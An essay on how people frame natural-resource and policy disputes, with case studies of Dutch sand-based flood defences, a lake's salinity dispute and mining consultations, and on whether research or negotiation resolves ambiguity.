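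Checking a frame against evidence is easier when its central question is separated from the factual claims that come with it. A farmer who asks "How can the farms get enough water?" may also claim that pumping does not lower the water table. If that claim is false, the farmer should give it up but may keep the question, which no measurement could show to be false. Evidence can also undermine a question if the question presupposes something false. If people ask how to stop a neighbouring province from draining their aquifer, but the province takes nothing from it, they need a different question.

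A frame is valid if its claims are consistent with the evidence, its question presupposes nothing false, and the question concerns something that matters to people affected by the decision. Without the third condition, somebody could validly frame a water conflict as a problem about the colour of the pumps, as long as they said nothing untrue. Applying that condition requires judgement, but people can give reasons for their judgements.

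Scholten and van Nispen describe a case in which it was important to separate questions from claims. In the early 2000s, the Dutch parliament set up a committee led by the politician Stef Blok to find out why the policy for integrating immigrants had failed. The committee commissioned a research institute to review the existing studies, which found that the policy had been relatively successful, especially in education and employment. The committee concluded that integration had been a total or partial success, but it credited the people involved rather than the policy. Leading politicians rejected this conclusion because the committee had not examined the cultural problems that had by then become central to the debate.

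Whether immigrants' children were doing better at school is a factual question, and a politician who denied the progress without evidence would have been wrong. But the committee measured integration by participation in the economy, which had been the aim of official policy in the 1990s, while its critics wanted to know whether newcomers were adopting Dutch norms and values. Figures on jobs could refute a claim that integration had failed in the labour market without answering the critics' question. That doesn't mean the critics were right about culture, because their claims also needed evidence.

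The committee was supposed to judge the matter but became a party to it. This is common, according to Bovens and 't Hart (1995). *Frame multiplicity and policy fiascoes* shows that analysts who evaluate failed policies tend to explain them in very different ways because of their own frames, and that each explanation distributes blame differently. If the people who judge frames have frames too, it may seem that nobody can say one frame is worse than another.

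However, the checks do not require a neutral judge. A farmer can point out a contradiction in a conservationist's frame, and the conservationist can show the farmer the measurements. Writing about hydrology in *Discussion of "Perceptual models of uncertainty for socio-hydrological systems"*, Ertsen (2018) accepts that people define reality through their daily practices, but denies that this makes all claims about what is real equally valid. He also says that we cannot use external nature as the referee for our claims, which is true in the sense that people have to choose what to measure and then interpret the result. But if two people have agreed on a gauge and how to read it, a falling reading is evidence against a prediction by one of them that the water would rise.

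### Frames that people adopt for advantage

The committee's opponents also said that the institute's experts had helped to make the policy they were evaluating. People often make such accusations about a frame they dislike, and they are sometimes right. In their 2008 paper, Brugnach and colleagues explicitly set motives aside and consider only what frames people have.

A frame isn't wrong just because the people who hold it have a stake in it. The sand miners on the Tabacay, for example, have a stake in treating sediment as a resource, and for them it really is one. If a stake were enough to disqualify a frame, most of the people with something to lose would have no say.

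But leaving out motives has drawbacks. A farmer who believes there is a water shortage and a farmer who claims there is one to get a subsidy may say the same words at a meeting but will behave differently afterwards. The second will find another frame once the subsidy goes to farmers who save water. A mediator who takes both at their word may spend months reconciling frames that one party never held. Leaving out motives also encourages people to produce frames, because anyone who can describe a position as a way of seeing the problem gains a claim to be heard.

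Secrecy makes it harder to tell a difference of framing from a dispute about facts. Dewulf and Biesbroek observe that an actor may hide knowledge that brings a competitive advantage. If a mining company says that its neighbours frame the river differently, but it holds unpublished measurements of pollution, much of the apparent ambiguity is the neighbours' lack of knowledge. Publishing the measurements would remove that part.

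People can also have more complicated motives for a framing than gain. Van Hulst and Yanow (2016), in *From policy frames to framing*, develop Schön and Rein's work into what they call a more politically sensitive account, and argue that how people frame an issue is intertwined with their identities. A farmer who accepted that the problem is excessive consumption would also be accepting the role of culprit. This gives the farmer a motive to speak of shortage instead, but it would be unfair to call that choice of words a trick. The review *Operationalizing ambiguity in sustainability science* reports the view that any claim to understand a complex system completely, including an expert's, can be political, because expertise depends on choices about what the system is and how to improve it.

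People can sometimes infer a motive from conduct. It suggests sincerity if someone keeps to a frame when it works against their interests, applies it to similar cases, and publishes data that would help their opponents. None of this shows whether the frame is valid, because a sincere person may have a hopeless frame and a lobbyist may draw attention to a problem that everyone else has missed.

### How much of ambiguity is a conflict of values

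In their table of kinds of uncertainty, Brugnach and colleagues list "different values and beliefs" under multiple frames. Ambiguity in this wide sense includes disputes about values. It would cover two people who agree on every fact about a dam and define the problem in the same way, but differ only in how much they would pay to save a species of fish.

Telling a difference of framing from a dispute about values matters to anyone who wants to know what two people who disagree would have to talk about, though it may not matter to a mediator who only wants to know that more data will not be enough. People who have defined a problem differently may find, after talking, that they can pursue both aims, whereas people who rank the same outcomes differently already understand each other and will probably have to bargain or vote.

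Klinke and Renn distinguish *interpretive* ambiguity, in which people draw different meanings from the same findings, from *normative* ambiguity, in which they disagree about whether a risk is tolerable or fair. Suppose a study finds slight changes in the blood of people who live near a factory. Experts might accept the measurements but disagree about whether the changes are an injury or a harmless response of the body, which is interpretive ambiguity. Even if everyone agreed that the changes were an injury, there could still be normative ambiguity about whether the neighbours should bear it so that the town can keep its jobs.

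Johansen and Rausand criticise this division as vague because either kind of ambiguity can give rise to the other, and it is hard to say where one stops. They warn that a conflict of values can take the form of a conflict about the quality of factual statements. For example, someone who thinks the factory is unjust to its neighbours may be quicker to see an injury in the blood tests. Johansen and Rausand propose three categories of their own and suggest how analysts should treat each. Linguistic ambiguity arises when a statement has several possible meanings, and analysts should make the statement more specific. Contextual ambiguity arises when people start from different premises or draw the boundaries of the analysis differently. Analysts should clarify the differing premises, though they add that this ambiguity may even be worth keeping because it provides several perspectives on a decision.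 Normative ambiguity arises when people's values or norms conflict, and analysts should make the value judgements explicit.

These categories come close to what we need, but they leave out ordinary factual disputes because Johansen and Rausand classify kinds of ambiguity rather than disagreements in general.

### Four questions to ask about a disagreement

The following test combines these writers' distinctions, but none of them proposes it. Nobody has yet checked whether different people using it would reach the same answers.

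1. Would a result that both sides accept in advance settle the matter? If so, the dispute is factual.
2. Does the dispute vanish when people replace the contested word? If so, it is conceptual.
3. Does a different ranking of outcomes remain when people agree on the facts and the words? If so, it is a dispute about values.
4. Are the parties answering different questions, so that both accounts could be true together? If so, they differ in framing.

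A real dispute often has several parts, so more than one answer can be yes.

The words "in advance" matter in the question about facts because, once a survey comes out, the losing side can usually find something wrong with the method. That is harder to do if the hydrologist and the farmers' adviser have already written down what reading at which wells would change their minds. A refusal to name any such result is harder to interpret, since the parties may have different frames or one of them may simply be stubborn. A dispute that isn't factual is therefore a difference of framing only if there is also a second question that somebody is trying to answer.

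The idea of replacing a word comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so the dispute ends once they separate the two meanings.

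Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in it means. To test for this, he suggests that they stop using the expression and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would at least partly resolve the original dispute. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was more than verbal. He offers this as a rule of thumb, with exceptions.

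We can try the method on the argument about whether ambiguity is a kind of uncertainty. Suppose neither Klinke and Renn nor Brugnach and colleagues could use the word "uncertainty". Both groups would agree that people sometimes lack scientific knowledge, that they sometimes interpret a situation in several ways, and that these conditions need different treatment. They would have little left to disagree about. The disagreement with van Asselt and Rotmans would partly remain, because one could still ask whether rival frames do anything besides cause gaps in knowledge.

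The method has limits. Chalmers notes that some words have consequences of their own. Two people may agree on exactly what an interrogator did and still seriously disagree about whether to call it torture, because the name affects how a community treats the act. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's miss some verbal disputes because they focus on what the disputed statement means. Miranda Vilchis separates disputes about terms, concepts and the things themselves. On this view, people who have replaced a term may still disagree about which concepts suit the subject.

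A difference of framing may not involve one party uttering a sentence and the other rejecting it, which is the form of dispute Chalmers starts from. The official says that the park's rules cost families income, and the villager says that the park threatens a way of life. Neither has denied what the other said, and replacing the word "compensation" with "money for lost income" would not change either position.

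To identify a dispute about values, it helps if each party lists the outcomes that matter before anyone ranks them. If the lists contain the same outcomes but the parties rank them differently, they disagree about values. If a conservationist lists the survival of a wetland and a farmer never thought of it, they differ in framing, at least at first. They can then combine their lists and rank everything on them. Sometimes the farmer will turn out to care about the wetland too. If the rankings still differ, the parties now have a clearer disagreement about values in place of a difference of framing.

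One can test for a difference of framing by joining the two accounts with "and" and checking whether both could be true. "The rules cost families income, and the park threatens their way of life" is consistent, but "The water table is falling, and the water table is not falling" is a contradiction, so people who hold its two halves have a factual dispute. Large frames usually contain some claims that are compatible and others that conflict. In the Guadiana, it could be true both that the farmers lack water and that they use too much for the wetland, but a particular farmer cannot have a legal right to pump from a well and also be breaking the law by doing so. The two accounts must also bear on one decision that the parties have to make together, or that somebody has to make for them, because a remark about the park and a remark about football could both be true without being rival framings.

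### An argument about a street carnival

Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead (2013), in *Ambiguity and Therapy in Risk Management*, describe a dispute to which we can apply all four questions. They were helping to plan an annual street carnival in Britain that attracted up to a million people, a crowd so large that it had become difficult to keep safe. At a planning meeting, a local government officer set out the advantages of a smaller carnival. A man close to the organisers showed by his gestures that he was very unhappy with this, and a confrontation followed.

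Part of the dispute is factual. The two men could agree in advance on how densely people can stand in a street before the danger of a crush becomes serious, then have the density measured at the worst corners. If it was well below the limit, the officer would lose his main argument. If it was above the limit, the organisers would have to accept some change, although they might prefer to lengthen the route rather than reduce the number of people.

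Another part of the disagreement may be conceptual. Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead found that the participants understood the safety of the carnival in several ways, and that some cared most about its precarious finances. If they replaced "the carnival's safety" with "the chance that somebody in the crowd gets hurt" and "the chance that the carnival still exists in ten years", they would probably find that some of them had been talking past each other, but the argument between the officer and the organisers' ally would continue.

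It is less clear whether the two men also disagreed about values. We can't tell from someone's objection to a smaller carnival whether they would accept more injuries to have a larger one. To find out, somebody would have to show both men the same figures and ask whether they would make that trade.

The difference of framing is the easiest to see, given what Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead learned from extensive fieldwork outside the meeting. In their reading, the organisers' ally saw the carnival as a symbol of freedom, particularly for ethnic groups to "reclaim the streets", so a smaller crowd threatened its purpose. The officer was asking how so many people could be safe in those streets, while the ally was concerned with whom the streets are for. Both accounts could be true, since the crowd may have been dangerously large and making it smaller may have taken away much of what the carnival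 meant.

Some people at the meeting suspected the officer of using technical arguments to hide hostility to the carnival. The four questions cannot settle whether they were right, and a crowd count would be equally accurate either way. The questions were also hard to apply in practice, because people seldom mentioned the carnival's symbolic meaning at these meetings. Anyone who relied on the minutes would probably have classified the whole argument as a factual dispute about crowd size.

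## Can more research reduce ambiguity?

People who are uncertain about a project often order more research. Brugnach, Dewulf and two colleagues questioned this habit in their 2011 article *More is not always better*. Van den Hoek, Brugnach and colleagues (2014), in *Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects*, adopt its conclusion that gathering information is "unfit to solve a situation of ambiguity". People who frame a problem differently are asking different questions, and a measurement answers only one of them.

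Research might even increase ambiguity. Van den Hoek's doctoral thesis, *Building on uncertainty* (2014), cites Marjolein van Asselt's point that new knowledge can reveal gaps nobody had noticed. In themselves, these gaps increase only epistemic uncertainty. They increase ambiguity if people interpret them differently.

If research could never reduce ambiguity, no study would ever end a dispute between rival frames. The weaker claim, that research rarely helps, allows exceptions, and we would want to know how those cases differ from the rest.

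### Two flood defences made of sand

Van den Hoek and colleagues studied two projects on the Dutch coast that follow an approach called Building with Nature. Engineers use sand, wind and currents to protect the land instead of relying only on dikes and barriers. Unlike a dike, sand placed in the sea moves, so nobody can say exactly where it will be in twenty years.

The Oyster Dam lies in the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the south-west Netherlands. Since engineers built a storm surge barrier there, hardly any new sand has come in from the North Sea, and the tidal flats that shelter the dam have been eroding. Two government agencies and an environmental organisation decided to put 425,000 cubic metres of sand along a stretch of about two kilometres in front of the dam, and to build an artificial oyster reef to slow further erosion. They finished in October 2013.

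The Sand Engine, a peninsula near Ter Heijde in South Holland, is about fifty times as large. Dredgers built it from 21.5 million cubic metres of sand between March and July 2011. Waves, currents and wind should spread the sand along the coast over 20 to 50 years.

For the Oyster Dam, the researchers attended two meetings and interviewed six people who worked on the project and ten stakeholders. For the Sand Engine, they attended three public information meetings and held nine interviews with people who had helped develop or run it. They did not interview the local residents who opposed the Sand Engine, so we know those residents' views from the meetings, the documents and the people they were arguing with.

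The researchers listed the uncertainties they found and coded each one as incomplete knowledge, unpredictability or ambiguity. They then ranked the uncertainties by how much each could hurt the project and by how many interviews and meetings it came up in. A possible extra cost of €500,000 counted as important, while a possible delay of one day did not. They counted interviews and meetings so that one person's favourite subject would not rank high. The highest-ranked uncertainties were all ambiguities.

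The criteria favoured this result. As Van den Hoek and colleagues point out, natural processes show their effects only after construction. A legal challenge from a fisherman can delay the work before then. At the Oyster Dam they also asked people which topics had caused the hardest discussions, which is a good way to find disagreements. Their ranking is therefore best read as a list of what could have stopped the projects, rather than of the uncertainties that matter most to the safety of the people living behind the sand.

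### Animals or bait

Climate researchers use the term *cascade of uncertainty* for the way uncertainty grows with each step from a global forecast to a regional scenario to an estimate of local damage. Van den Hoek and colleagues extended the idea to ambiguity. In their cascades, one uncertainty gives rise to another. For example, a gap in knowledge can lead to ambiguity when people interpret it differently. They note that Warmink and colleagues showed in 2010 that analysts can often split one uncertainty in an environmental model into several more specific ones, sometimes of different kinds. But Warmink and colleagues studied models and did not address how a gap in knowledge turns into a dispute between people.

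One cascade at the Oyster Dam began with the worms and other small organisms that live in the tidal flat. The new sand would suffocate most of them. The project team expected others to move in from elsewhere in the estuary, but nobody knew how quickly. A local environmental group saw the organisms as animals and objected to killing them, while an organisation of amateur fishermen saw them as bait, which is free on the flat and expensive in shops, and objected to having much less of it for perhaps five years.

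Both groups had a reason to ask how fast the worms would return. But even if biologists had shown that the flat would recover in two years, the environmentalists would still have had to decide whether the project justified killing the animals already living there, and the fishermen would still have needed somewhere to dig in the meantime.

Both disputes ended without such a study. The team met the environmentalists several times and learned that they expected the sand to cover the whole flat, although the design covered only half. Once they understood the design and its purpose, they dropped their opposition and stopped asking for data on the recovery. "So, then you sacrifice a few hundred thousand beach worms. Well, fine," one of them told the researchers. The fishermen had a permit for the flat, and the team believed that the law did not require it to offer them anything in return. But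 the team wanted to avoid a conflict, so it agreed with the fishermen on another place to collect bait.

Van den Hoek presents the meetings with the environmentalists as a case in which a gap in knowledge stopped mattering once people had resolved an ambiguity. That seems right, but part of the dispute was a mistake about the design, and correcting it took no research because the team already had the facts.

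### The drinking-water dispute

The second cascade began with uncertainty about exactly how the Sand Engine, a large peninsula in front of the beach, would change the flow of groundwater under the dunes behind it. The local drinking-water company feared that polluted groundwater from one part of the dunes would reach its supply, and asked for more research. The project team relied on its environmental impact assessment and thought a few minor precautions would be enough. It answered the company's questions, but the company sent them again.

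The company then said it would file an official complaint, which could have delayed the project past an important budget deadline. The team gave in and commissioned a groundwater study, which showed that the peninsula could significantly affect the drinking water unless the team took further precautions. After negotiations, the two sides agreed on a drainage pipe with a pumping station to keep the groundwater at its original level. The team also changed the design of the nearby beach and promised to monitor the groundwater. One interviewee admitted that the team's knowledge "just wasn't sufficiently accurate".

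This counts against a strict reading of the theory. The researchers had coded the dispute as ambiguity. The two sides had failed to settle it by exchanging arguments, and they made progress only when somebody did more research.

A defender of the strict reading could say that this was never ambiguity. Van den Hoek writes that the team came to accept the company's view as the correct one, which is an odd way to describe a frame. In his list of the Sand Engine's uncertainties, the entry under ambiguity is whether the project will affect drinking water quality, a question hydrologists can answer. The dispute also passes the test for a factual one, since the company had asked in advance for the study that settled it.

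But this defence would make the claim true by definition. If we stop calling a dispute ambiguous as soon as research settles it, no field study could ever show that research reduces ambiguity. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to classify each dispute before anyone did the research and keep that label whatever happened, but here they classified it afterwards.

The two sides also interpreted the gap in their knowledge differently. Both knew about it, but the team saw it as a minor concern and the company saw it as a reason not to go ahead. The study ended that disagreement by filling the gap, but they still had to negotiate what to build. According to one interviewee, the company objected partly because the team had never fully involved it, so an earlier invitation might have led to the same study with less conflict.

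### How the other disputes ended

Research achieved much less in the argument about swimmers. Everyone agreed that the currents around the Sand Engine would be hard to predict. The project team concluded that it needed warning signs and well-trained lifeguards, while a residents' committee called "Stop the Sand Engine" was convinced there would be accidents. The committee also expected ammunition dumped at sea after the Second World War to end up on the beach, although the dredging ships had grids to keep it out and the sea bed was scanned with sonar first.

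The team eventually commissioned a forecast of the swimming conditions. The committee remained unconvinced and, by the team's account, declined to meet the team. The ministry went ahead despite the committee's objections. EcoShape, the foundation that ran the Building with Nature programme and funded van den Hoek's research, says in its guide *Visualising and managing uncertainties* that one unwritten aim of the study may have been to reassure the public. The guide also reports that the size of an uncertainty did not seem to matter, because neither the documents nor the interviews mentioned a maximum acceptable error. If nobody has set a limit on the uncertainty, a more precise forecast cannot bring it below that limit.

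Events after construction could also be interpreted either way. On one weekend in August 2012, lifeguards carried out about 80 rescues at the Sand Engine, and one person died there of a heart attack. Supporters could cite the rescues as evidence that the lifeguards were doing their job, and opponents as evidence of the danger they had warned about.

In his thesis, van den Hoek lists what the teams did about each of the important disputes:

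| Project | Dispute | What the team did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand Engine | Would it endanger the drinking water? | Commissioned a study, then negotiated | The two sides agreed on a pumping station |
| Sand Engine | Would swimmers and beach visitors be safe? | Provided signs, lifeguards, scans and a forecast | The committee remained unconvinced |
| Sand Engine | Would sand block Scheveningen harbour? | Reassured the city and agreed what to do if it happened | The plan dealt with the issue early |
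| Sand Engine | Would dredging firms work for half the usual price? | Approached the firms early | The budget proved sufficient |
| Oyster Dam | Where should ships dredge the sand? | Searched for a site with the fishing and shellfish sectors | Everyone agreed on the location |
| Oyster Dam | Would drifting sand smother the oysters? | Drew up a new design with the oyster growers | Opposition declined |
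| Oyster Dam | Was it acceptable to kill the sea-bed animals? | Explained the project in meetings | The environmentalists dropped their opposition |
| Oyster Dam | Should the fishermen get another place for bait? | Negotiated | They got one |
| Oyster Dam | Should fishermen get new fishing grounds? | Negotiated | They got them |

New research was decisive in only one of these disputes, but this doesn't show how often research succeeds, because the Oyster Dam team hardly tried it. The team commissioned no forecasts of how the sand would develop and relied on meetings and negotiation from the start.

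The end of a dispute also doesn't show that anyone's frame changed. Fishermen who receive new fishing grounds can stop objecting without changing how they see the problem. The oyster growers at first stayed away from meetings and called the project a "deathblow" in the regional press. They said their objections were substantive, but several interviewees suspected that they wanted money. If the interviewees were right, part of that ambiguity was bargaining for money.

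### Cascades that researchers trace backwards

Every cascade that van den Hoek and colleagues drew ended in ambiguity, because they picked the most important ambiguities first and then traced each one back to the other uncertainties behind it. This method cannot show how many uncertainties never lead to an important ambiguity. For example, their list for the Sand Engine includes the unknown risk of flooding in the cellars of nearby houses, which did not lead to one. To find out how often such uncertainties do, researchers would have to start with them and trace their effects forwards.

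The evidence also comes from only two projects, both in the same country and with the same style of engineering. Brugnach helped develop both the theory and the study. The researchers drew the links between uncertainties themselves, using what people had told them. The drinking-water case is more convincing than the others because someone removed one uncertainty and the next one changed.

Brugnach and van den Hoek (2023), in *Embracing ambiguity in climate change adaptation*, returned to the same two projects to ask whether managers would do better if they treated uncertainties as cascades. They report major benefits, including more flexibility and earlier warning of conflicts. This is plausible, because a team that cannot settle an argument about safety directly could look for an earlier link in the chain, such as the shape of the sand or the quality of the forecasts. Neither team had used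 the method, though, so the paper infers in hindsight what it might have offered. The analysis is a reason to try the method on a new project, but it adds no cases to the evidence on research and ambiguity.

### Evidence from other Dutch waters

In *Uncertainty management strategies*, Raadgever, Dieperink and colleagues (2011) asked which uncertainties of any kind, not just ambiguities, Dutch water boards (elected regional authorities) had met while carrying out the Water Framework Directive. This European law requires governments to improve the quality and ecology of their waters. They read reports and minutes and interviewed 16 key people from six boards.

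The officials did not know enough about the current state of their waters and could not predict what their measures would achieve. They could restore a stream, for instance, but could hardly say whether or when particular species would come back. These uncertainties worsened the ambiguity about how ambitious the ecological goals should be. The researchers here had not set out to draw cascades, but they found the same kind of link as van den Hoek and colleagues, which makes it less likely that the link was produced by van den Hoek and colleagues' method.

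The boards gathered data and consulted experts, which reduced some of the gaps, though several interviewees thought the boards had not done enough. The boards also held many meetings with other authorities and interest groups. Raadgever and colleagues credit these meetings with an apparently significant reduction in ambiguity, particularly among public bodies. Farmers' organisations and conservationists still had fundamentally different perspectives when they responded to the draft plans. The boards did the research and held the meetings at the same time, so we cannot separate their effects. The interviewees were also judging a process they had run themselves.

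*Scientific knowledge use and addressing uncertainties about climate change and ecosystem functioning* (Veraart, Klostermann and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when new information arrived in a dispute over Lake Volkerak-Zoom, a freshwater lake that farmers use for irrigation. From 1991, algae often made the water unusable in late summer. The authorities wanted to let in salt water to get rid of the algae, but then the farmers would need fresh water from elsewhere. The researchers used 19 interviews from 2011 and the lead researcher's observations of meetings between 2007 and 2014.

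Around 2010, farmers and others rejected official studies of how much fresh water they would need and what it would cost. The authorities then organised joint fact-finding, in which the parties investigate a question together. In 2014 people still raised much the same doubts, but they no longer dismissed the results. The research had given them a shared account of what they did not know, though they were still uncertain. In 2018 they were still negotiating over who would pay for the new water supply.

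Meanwhile, monitoring showed that the algae were declining on their own. This disrupted an agreement between the farmers' organisation, nature groups and water managers that salt water was the best remedy. More information had increased uncertainty, as the theory allows, but the measurements were still useful because they showed that the parties had agreed on how to solve a problem that was shrinking. One interviewee, however, complained that the government was using the news to postpone a decision that was really about money.

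Some of the confusion at the lake came from different definitions of salt water, not from missing data. When the interviewer asked what counted as salt water, people gave figures between 350 and 18,000 milligrams of chloride per litre, yet in meetings they talked as if they agreed. A forecast that the lake would turn "salty" would have meant very different things to them, and they could have prevented this by agreeing on a number.

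Veraart and colleagues' classification is partly a matter of judgement. The lead researcher observed the policy team while helping it plan its research. In 2014 he held 17 more interviews for a different project, which the researchers used to check and refine their conclusions. They do not present the results of these interviews, so readers cannot use them to judge how people's views had changed since 2011.

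### When facts help

These cases suggest a check that people could make before paying for a study, although none of the researchers proposes it in this form. Each side writes down what it would want to do for every result the study might produce. The study can bring the two sides to the same decision only if their answers match for at least one result that could really occur.

Research could settle the drinking-water dispute. Both sides could have accepted the original plan if the groundwater had turned out to be safe, and both could accept a plan with better protection when it turned out to be at risk. Research probably could not settle the argument about swimmers. The project team wanted to build the Sand Engine and would have responded to a worse forecast by adding lifeguards, while the committee wanted the government to cancel it and did not say what forecast would change its mind. When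 the two sides would make different choices whatever the research found, they have to deal with the difference in what they are asking for, as the Oyster Dam team did when it looked for another place to dig for worms.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a study will reduce ambiguity. The study may produce a result other than the ones people said would matter, or the losing side may not trust the people who did it. This is why it helped at Lake Volkerak-Zoom that the parties investigated together. People may also refuse to honour a condition they wrote down. But if they cannot name any result that would matter to them, they learn before paying for the study that it probably won't settle their disagreement.

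A study that fails the check may still be worth doing. Engineers have been developing a model that predicts swimming conditions at the Sand Engine two days ahead. It may never persuade the committee that the beach is safe, but lifeguards can use it to decide when to keep people out of the water.

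## What can people do when they frame a problem differently?

When people disagree about what the problem is, they can study it further, but they can also campaign, talk, bargain or fight. In *More is not always better*, Brugnach, Dewulf and colleagues call these five strategies rational problem solving, persuasion, dialogical learning, negotiation and opposition. People in the Upper Guadiana have used all five, according to *Tackling ambiguity in the management of natural resources*, Enviweb's summary of the article.

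In *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making*, Dewulf and Biesbroek sort strategies for dealing with different frames in two ways. The first is whether people act alone, for their own benefit, or coordinate with others. The second is whether they try to reduce the variety of frames or work with it.

| Strategy | Alone or together | Variety of frames | In the Upper Guadiana |
|---|---|---|---|
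| Rational problem solving | Either | Reduce it | The authorities backed limits on pumping with scientific evidence and monitoring data. |
| Persuasion | Alone | Reduce it | WWF and other environmentalists ran awareness campaigns and educational programmes. |
| Opposition | Alone | Reduce it | Some farmers' groups ignored the limits. |
| Negotiation | Together | Work with it | The parties gradually moved from confrontation towards bargaining. |
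| Dialogical learning | Together | Work with it | Researchers used participatory methods to help people develop a joint frame. |

Rational problem solving belongs with the strategies that reduce variety, though Dewulf and Biesbroek do not place it in this scheme. It is a joint strategy only if the parties choose the experts and the question together.

### Making one frame prevail

Rational problem solving assumes that a problem has one correct frame and that science can identify it. Experts build a model or carry out a study, and the authorities act on the result. In the Guadiana, for example, hydrologists could estimate how much water the aquifer receives in an average year, and the authorities could set quotas that add up to that amount. This produces a clear decision with reasons that anyone can check. The approach fails when people accept the calculation but have a question it doesn't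 answer, such as who should get less water. As Enviweb describes them, the farmers see a problem of fairness, because they think agriculture's contribution to the economy entitles them to water.

Persuasion also assumes that one frame is best, but here people try to get others to adopt it voluntarily, through campaigns, lobbying or education. If it works, former opponents become supporters and nobody has to police them. In *Finding shared solutions in landscape or natural resource management through social learning*, Buchecker, Fankhauser and Gaus (2021) observe that planners and officials tend to blame opposition to environmental measures on ignorance, and so call for information campaigns. Such a campaign won't persuade a landowner who already knows why the planners want to restore a river and objects to losing a field. Persuasion can also succeed for bad reasons. Dewulf and Biesbroek mention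 political operators who promote a favourite proposal with symbols that arouse the same emotions in large numbers of people. Support gained this way is not evidence that their frame is good.

In opposition, people assume they can impose their frame on others or safely ignore everyone else's. A powerful group may keep its rivals out of the decision. A weaker one can protest, use a veto if it has one, or refuse to comply. Opposition sometimes brings a quick victory, and it may be the only way for a weak group to be heard. But the losers usually still live in the same river basin, where a farmer who rejects a water quota can keep pumping at night, and the authorities then have to pay for inspectors.

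### Learning and bargaining

Dialogical learning works only if people can question their own frames, listen to others and change their minds. A neutral facilitator might ask the participants to play one another's parts, so that a farmer has to argue for the wetland. The participants might also build a model together by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a farmer draws an arrow from crop prices to pumping, and a conservationist continues it from pumping to the wetland, both can see that they had been looking at different parts of the same causal chain. Buchecker and colleagues cite a success with a similar method in Switzerland, where hunters and foresters had long been in conflict over a forest that protects people from avalanches. The two groups resolved the conflict after exchanging maps of how each understood the problem.

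Dialogical learning aims for what Brugnach and Ingram call a connected frame, a shared view of the problem that includes the participants' different concerns. In the Guadiana, one such frame would be the question of how the farms and the wetland could both survive a long drought. Brugnach and Ingram admit that dialogical learning takes considerable social skill and that conflict or polarisation can make it impossible.

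For such cases they suggest negotiation, in which the parties keep their frames and look for a fair deal. The parties share information strategically, so a farmer may not reveal the smallest payment she would accept. The outcome may be better for everyone, or one side may gain at the other's expense. The Oyster Dam team negotiated when it found the fishermen another place to dig for bait. Negotiation fails if somebody can do better without a deal, or if people refuse to trade what is at stake, as the villagers in the nature park might with their way of life.

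### Accepting one agreement for different reasons

Dewulf and Biesbroek point out that an agreement can make sense within several frames, possibly for different reasons. Suppose the government offers to pay farmers in the Guadiana basin to replace maize with a crop that needs less water. Conservationists and farmers may both accept the scheme without adopting each other's view, conservationists because it protects the wetland and farmers because they think society owes them compensation for giving up their water.

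A deal is possible if there is at least one arrangement that both the farmers and the conservationists would accept. A shared frame is much harder to achieve, because the two groups would also have to agree on what problem an arrangement should solve.

The difference becomes important when circumstances change. If several wet years refilled the aquifer, the conservationists might want to spend the money elsewhere, while the farmers would still think they were owed it. If both groups had agreed that the purpose was to get the farms and the wetland through droughts, they would have some guidance for wet years. Without a shared purpose, they have to write rules for such cases in advance or bargain again. Governments that backed the same rule on AI for different reasons would have to do the same. Still, an agreement of this kind doesn't require anyone to change their view of the problem first,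 and it can last a long time because each party has its own reason to keep it.

### Why participation often changes so little

Governments increasingly invite the public to help manage water and land, but Brugnach and Ingram argue that the decisions tend to reflect few of the participants' views. They attribute this partly to unequal power and partly to how agencies produce knowledge. Experts typically define a problem and then collect facts about it, mainly from natural science and economics. They may disregard other people's contributions if these come in the wrong form.

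Brugnach and Ingram describe Native American and rural Hispanic people who had lived in the American Southwest for centuries but could not assert their rights to water, because they had no hydrological records of past flows and uses. Their evidence was oral history and direct experience. Even good records can leave out what matters most to people. In northern New Mexico, farmers share irrigation ditches called *acequias* and clean them together. When someone transfers a water right to a user elsewhere, the community loses that person's labour and participation as well as the water. An economist who compared only the value of the water in its old and new uses would miss this loss.

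Brugnach and Ingram's argument applies easily to consultations over the oil sands of northern Alberta, though they do not describe a particular one. If officials ask Aboriginal residents how to limit the damage from a new mine, the residents can explain where they fish and perhaps get a waste pond moved. But they cannot usefully say that the land should have no mine, because the officials decided that before calling the meeting.

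Opponents of an iron mine at Kallak in northern Sweden made this complaint. For *Managing Intractable Natural Resource Conflicts*, Johansson (2023) followed the dispute for five years and interviewed representatives of 15 organisations, including two reindeer-herding communities of the indigenous Sami people. The mine's opponents said that the company never seriously considered having no mine in its consultations, and that they themselves lacked the time and money to participate on equal terms. One herders' representative compared the meetings to "talking to burglars before they commit a break-in". People who favoured the mine thought the same consultations were fairly good. They saw the purpose as finding out how the mine would affect the area and dealing with any difficulties, and the meetings more or less did that.

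### Producing knowledge together

Brugnach and Ingram propose that the people concerned produce knowledge together. Scientists and residents first agree on what the problem is and what they want to achieve. They then choose the questions to study, collect the data and draw conclusions together. In Alberta, they might ask, before anyone designed a mine, whether families could still live off the land and pass on their knowledge of it.

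Brugnach and Ingram also think this would produce better facts. Official figures are often averages from a few monitoring sites, whereas the people who open and close the gates of a New Mexican ditch know what happens to particular fields. But local knowledge needs checking too. Brugnach and Ingram warn that outside interests can influence supposedly local claims, just as companies can fake a grassroots campaign, and that the only defence is to expose where the claims come from.

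The process needs a leader whom all sides trust, preferably someone with no stake in the outcome and no formal authority. The leader brings people together in person, agrees ground rules with them and tries to reduce the effects of status differences. Brugnach and Ingram hope powerful participants will become more accommodating if they have to explain and justify themselves.

This hope is the weakest part of the proposal. Brugnach and Ingram say people collaborate because they need one another, but a government that can approve a mine without the residents' consent doesn't need them very much. The residents may also have better options than talking. At Kallak, several opponents told Johansson they found protest more useful than consultation because they had so little influence over the permit. Buchecker and colleagues cite an earlier study of a negotiation in which the participants' ideas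 did not converge. The researchers there blamed unequal power and the participants' failure to see that they depended on one another.

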